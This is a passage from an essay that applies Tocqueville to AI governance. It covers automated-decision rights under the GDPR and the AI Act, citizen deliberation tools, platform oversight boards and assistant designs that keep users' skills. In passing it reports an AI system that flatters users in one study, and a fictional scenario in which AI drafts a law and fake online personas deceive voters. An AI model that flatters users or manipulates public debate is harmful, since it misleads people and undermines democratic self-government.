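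The administration has also opposed a state AI law in court. Minnesota banned AI tools that add realistic nudity to pictures of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on free-speech grounds, and the Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused in September to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue and hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The company has appealed. For now, a procedural rule has protected a state's law against a rich company and the federal government, though no court has yet decided whether the ban is constitutional.

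Tocqueville's argument for local liberty supports the states less than they might hope. He valued small places where ordinary people ran things, and California now has more inhabitants than the whole of France had in 1831. When Congress overrides a state law, Californians lose a decision made by a legislature closer to them than Washington, but they don't lose the direct self-government of a town meeting. Developers can also fairly say that they can't train a separate model for every state, so the strictest large state may set the rules for everyone. Congress could therefore plausibly decide what a model may do at all, but whether a school uses it to mark essays is a local matter. A federal law that took such local choices away would do the kind of harm Tocqueville feared. A national minimum that states could exceed would do much less.

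### Forms when a computer decides

European law has the most developed formal procedures for automated decisions. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply when a contract requires such a decision, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises it. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, people still have the right to human intervention, to put their side of the case and to contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

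The EU's Court of Justice has closed two obvious ways round this. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated people's scores but left lenders to decide on the loans. In 2023 the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. In 2025 it ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of how the system had actually used her data. A complex formula would not meet that requirement, but it might be enough to tell her what difference other data would have made.

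The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision, even where an official or manager makes the final choice. The right covers listed high-risk uses, including hiring, credit and welfare benefits. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to postpone the Act's main requirements for these uses from August 2026 to December 2027, so people still depend mostly on the GDPR. The European Commission has also proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, which would make automation easier to justify.

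These rights are forms in Tocqueville's sense, because they slow down a bank or a ministry and give the individual time to answer. Their weak point is the human reviewer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. Participants in Shaw and Nave's study mostly accepted a chatbot's wrong answers, which suggests why. An official who has three minutes for each case and can already see the computer's decision will usually agree with it.

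A better review procedure would have the reviewer reach a view before seeing the computer's answer, and would require the office to prove its case. Victims of Robodebt could ask for a review, but they had to find the payslips to disprove the debts themselves.

### A net of small rules

Critics of such laws can quote Tocqueville, who describes the guardian state as covering society with "small complicated rules, minute and uniform". The GDPR has 99 articles, and the AI Act has 113, plus 13 annexes. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janßen and colleagues estimated that the GDPR drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the arrival of new ones. Some of those apps were no loss, but a large company can afford lawyers more easily than a small competitor or a village sports club that wants to keep a list of its members, so rules meant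 to restrain large companies can end up protecting them from competition.

The objection holds for some rules. Consent notices on websites were supposed to give people a moment to consider who could track them, but most people now click whatever makes the notice disappear. The notice delays them without getting them to think about tracking.

But it treats all rules alike. A duty to give reasons to a rejected borrower restrains the bank and leaves the borrower freer to act, whereas the paperwork for a climbing frame stops a father from building one. A useful test of any rule is therefore whether it slows down the stronger party or the weaker one. The Austrian woman's explanation passes this test, but the sports club's paperwork does not. A legislator who applied the test would exempt more small associations and leave more of the enforcement to courts, because a court acts only when someone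 complains, while a regulator can require forms from everyone.

### A machine that looks for common ground

Formal procedures protect people from decisions others have made, and some researchers hope that AI can also help people make more decisions together. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. In groups of about five, British participants each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The AI drafted several statements that the group might support, predicted how each member would rank them and put forward the one most likely to win the group's support. Members then criticised the statement, and the AI revised it.

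More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The revised statements also gave weight to the minority's criticisms, which suggests that the AI did not simply impose the majority view. However, the human mediators were other participants, so a skilled professional might have done better.

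The participants mostly wrote to the machine rather than to each other. Nobody had to chair the discussion or calm an angry neighbour, so they got an agreed text without practising the art of working together that Tocqueville thought associations taught. This matters less if the alternative was no discussion at all, as it would be for most people on most questions.

Later projects have involved far more people and given the machine a smaller part. In early 2025 Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county asked residents what they wanted over the next 25 years. About 8,000 of them suggested ideas and voted on one another's, and software from Jigsaw, a Google company, sorted and summarised the results. The residents saw what their neighbours wanted, as readers of a local newspaper might, and their local government could act on the results but did not have to.

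AI can also make it easier to force a public vote. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system finds public anger over immigration, drafts a mass deportation law and organises the collection of signatures within days. Fake citizens argue for the law online in convincing local dialects, and it passes with 58% of the vote. He calls this future "Automated Plebiscites" and contrasts it with "Augmented Deliberation", where AI would help people think a proposal through. To achieve the second, he recommends labels on AI-generated content, AI platforms that serve the public interest and independent audits of algorithms.

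The scenario is fictional, but it illustrates a real problem with formal procedures. Switzerland requires 100,000 signatures within 18 months for a constitutional initiative. The threshold matters partly because collecting that many signatures takes so much work that a proposal needs many committed supporters. If software does the work, reaching the threshold is much weaker evidence of that commitment. Altman's remedies address deception, but a country might also need to restore the delay that software removes, for instance by requiring several months of public hearings between the last signature and the vote.

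### Fifty-one citizens for each platform

Citizens could also have power over the platforms themselves. Aytac's *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* proposes a board of 51 randomly selected citizens for each of a country's largest social media and search companies. Members would serve for three years, and a third of them would be replaced each year. A board could freeze or veto an algorithm that ranks what users see, or introduce a new one. It would have to justify its decisions at public hearings, and courts could review whether those decisions respected free speech and concerned public debate.

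Members would receive training and have ten expert advisers, one chosen by each of the ten biggest political parties. They could also make rival experts argue in front of them, as a jury hears both sides.

Aytac prefers this to ordinary regulation because politicians have an interest in how visible they and their opponents are. He compares giving them control of the ranking to letting a defendant pick his own jury. He also prefers random selection to election, because campaigns favour people with money and organisation.

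This is the closest of the current proposals to Tocqueville's secondary bodies of private citizens, and the members would certainly learn by deciding. But if five companies each had a board of 51, only 255 people in the whole country would be members. A board that small is also an unreliable sample. If 45% of the public favoured a change to a feed, a simple random draw of 51 people would contain a majority for it nearly one time in four. The members also could not be voted out, which is the political theorist Cristina Lafont's objection to giving such bodies power over policy.

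The plan covers feeds and search results, not AI assistants. An assistant's influence is harder for a board to review because it is spread across millions of private answers instead of one ranking. A board could still question a company about the written rules it gives its assistant and how often people ask the assistant to make decisions for them.

### Tools that give work back

McCord would start with the design of the tools. In his essay for the Cosmos Institute, he argues that an assistant can make the first move in people's thinking, and he calls for builders who "return resistance at the point where it can strengthen the user". He has in mind something like the New England town, which taught people self-government through small tasks. An assistant of this kind might ask Elena for her own angle on a story before offering one. A reader commenting on the essay asks whether the big AI companies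 would ever build in such friction, given that they grow by being convenient.

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released study modes in which an assistant asks questions and gives hints before it gives an answer. However, users have to choose these modes and can leave them at any time.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should not encourage people to use it or rely on it more than is good for them. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply provide it unless they have said they want to improve their own skills. Claude should give emotional support to someone who turns to it for that, but should also care that the person has other people to turn to. The constitution also says that Claude should protect people's ability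 to reason for themselves and help them see more wisely "by their own lights".

The standard of reflection works well in ordinary cases, such as when Owen gets his restaurant without a lesson in how to choose one. It is weaker against slow dependence, because he might endorse each request but not all of them together, and a model with access to only one conversation at a time can't easily add them up. It also doesn't resolve the case of someone who has thought about it and would still prefer a guardian. And the standard comes from a company's own document, which the company can rewrite without asking its users.

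The best trial of a tool designed to preserve skill took place in a Turkish high school. For *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand students practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a tutor version or no AI. The tutor gave hints that teachers had helped to write and withheld full answers. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. All the students then took an exam without help. Compared with those who had practised without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower and students who had used the tutor scored about the same.

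The design prevented the harm, but students who used it ended up no better at mathematics than those who used a textbook and their own notes. Besides responding differently, the tutor had the correct solutions, whereas the ordinary chatbot was often wrong, so bad answers may explain some of the gap between them. Still, because the researchers assigned the design, this is better evidence than the experiments in which people chose whether to ask for hints. The trial covered schoolchildren over a few sessions, and no comparable trial has yet followed working adults for a year.

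In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that give people a chance to think before they see a tool's advice. In the study, 199 people chose ingredients to make meals healthier, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. They followed bad advice less often than those who simply got the advice with an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited most.

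### Builders or legislators

McCord thinks tools like these are a better remedy than regulation, and he says Tocqueville left no policy programme. His best argument is that no statute can restore the habit of self-government once people have lost it. For example, a law requiring a company to add a study mode can't make anyone want to study.

But the claim about Tocqueville is hard to reconcile with 2.4.7. He wanted an active and powerful government that could not abuse its strength, and he says "the main objects of legislators" in the coming age are to set clear limits on the government, secure individual rights and help each person keep his independence. The first remedy in the chapter is to divide up the administration. Tocqueville also thought that town liberties had to exist in the laws for a long time before they became habits, so he would not have asked people to choose between laws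 and habits.

The larger difficulty is that a builder who decides how much resistance a billion people need is acting as their guardian, even if he wants them to outgrow him. They can't vote him out, and he may change his mind when a rival's more obliging product takes his customers. The law can help without dictating the tool's design. It could require companies to let independent researchers test what people can do after a year with an assistant, and to let users take their records to a competitor. Courts and the press would then have evidence to use. McCord is right that builders have more direct influence on what a user does in the next ten minutes, but Tocqueville's safeguards are meant for times when the people with influence are less well-meaning than McCord.

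Tocqueville did share McCord's main concern. He wished that the rulers of his time would "set less value on the work, and more upon the workman".

### Convenience and paternalism

Customers mostly value the work a tool does for them. Participants in Buçinca's study disliked the designs that helped them, and more than half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' test chose to keep talking to the flattering AI. A company that adds friction will probably lose users if its competitors don't add it too.

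This is a strong objection when people buy assistants for themselves, but schools, hospitals and employers buy them too. A hospital that wants its doctors to be able to spot polyps when the system is down has a reason to pay for a tool that keeps them in practice. Ordinary customers also pay for things that take effort, such as gyms and piano lessons, when they can see the results. But nobody sees their judgement improving. Published tests of what users can do without the assistant would make that improvement more visible and help companies that want to compete on it.

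If companies won't build friction into their tools, a government could require it, for example by making assistants ask for the user's own view before they give advice. People would have good reason to resent this. A tired nurse who wants to know a bus time, or a disabled man who can use a website only with an assistant's help, has not asked to be taught. A state that restricted help to improve its citizens would be managing their small affairs in a new way, and the restrictions would most burden those with the least time.

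Free institutions have always required some effort that people would rather avoid. New England towns fined people who refused office, and courts still summon jurors whether or not they want to come. Such duties are easier to defend because they serve other people as well as the person who performs them. American airline pilots, for example, must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. Few people would call this rule paternalistic, because passengers need a pilot who can fly when the autopilot fails. A similar rule for doctors or judges who use AI would be reasonable if good evidence showed that they were losing skills.

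People can also agree to restrain themselves. Aytac gives the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette but still votes for a smoking ban. Users of an assistant might also support limits that they would never select in a menu. A school's parents could meet and decide that homework help should come as hints, and they could change the rule the next year if it failed. They would then have chosen the friction themselves.

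Requiring people to show that they had thought before voting would be much harder to accept, because someone would have to judge whether their thinking was good enough. Mississippi's registrars once judged whether applicants understood the state constitution well enough to vote, and they used that power to keep Black citizens off the rolls.
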